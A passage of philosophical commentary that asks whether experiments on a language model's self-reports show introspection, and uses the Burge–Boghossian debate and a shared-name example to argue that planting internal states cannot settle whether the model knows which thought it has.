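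This is good evidence that a model's descriptions of itself depend on stored states that a reader of the transcript can't see, though the paper describes its results as preliminary. It isn't yet evidence of introspection. Alcohol also changes how people describe themselves without giving them a better view of their own minds. To test for introspection, researchers would have to plant a particular state and check whether the model can report it correctly rather than simply act on it.

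Even a perfect score on such a test would leave the question about John open. Researchers can plant or remove only what is inside the model, and that can be the same for Nina and Omar. No edit to the vectors would turn a report about Nina's brother into one about Omar's, although giving Omar the phone might. The model can correctly report in both conversations that it is thinking about the user's brother, and Burge would accept this as knowledge of what it thinks. Boghossian would point out that it still can't tell the two thoughts apart. A higher score wouldn't settle their disagreement about whether knowing what you think requires being able to tell your thought from others that would seem the same. The chatbot could find out which John it was talking about by asking for a surname, but then it would be investigating its surroundings, which people aren't supposed to need to do to know their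 own thoughts.
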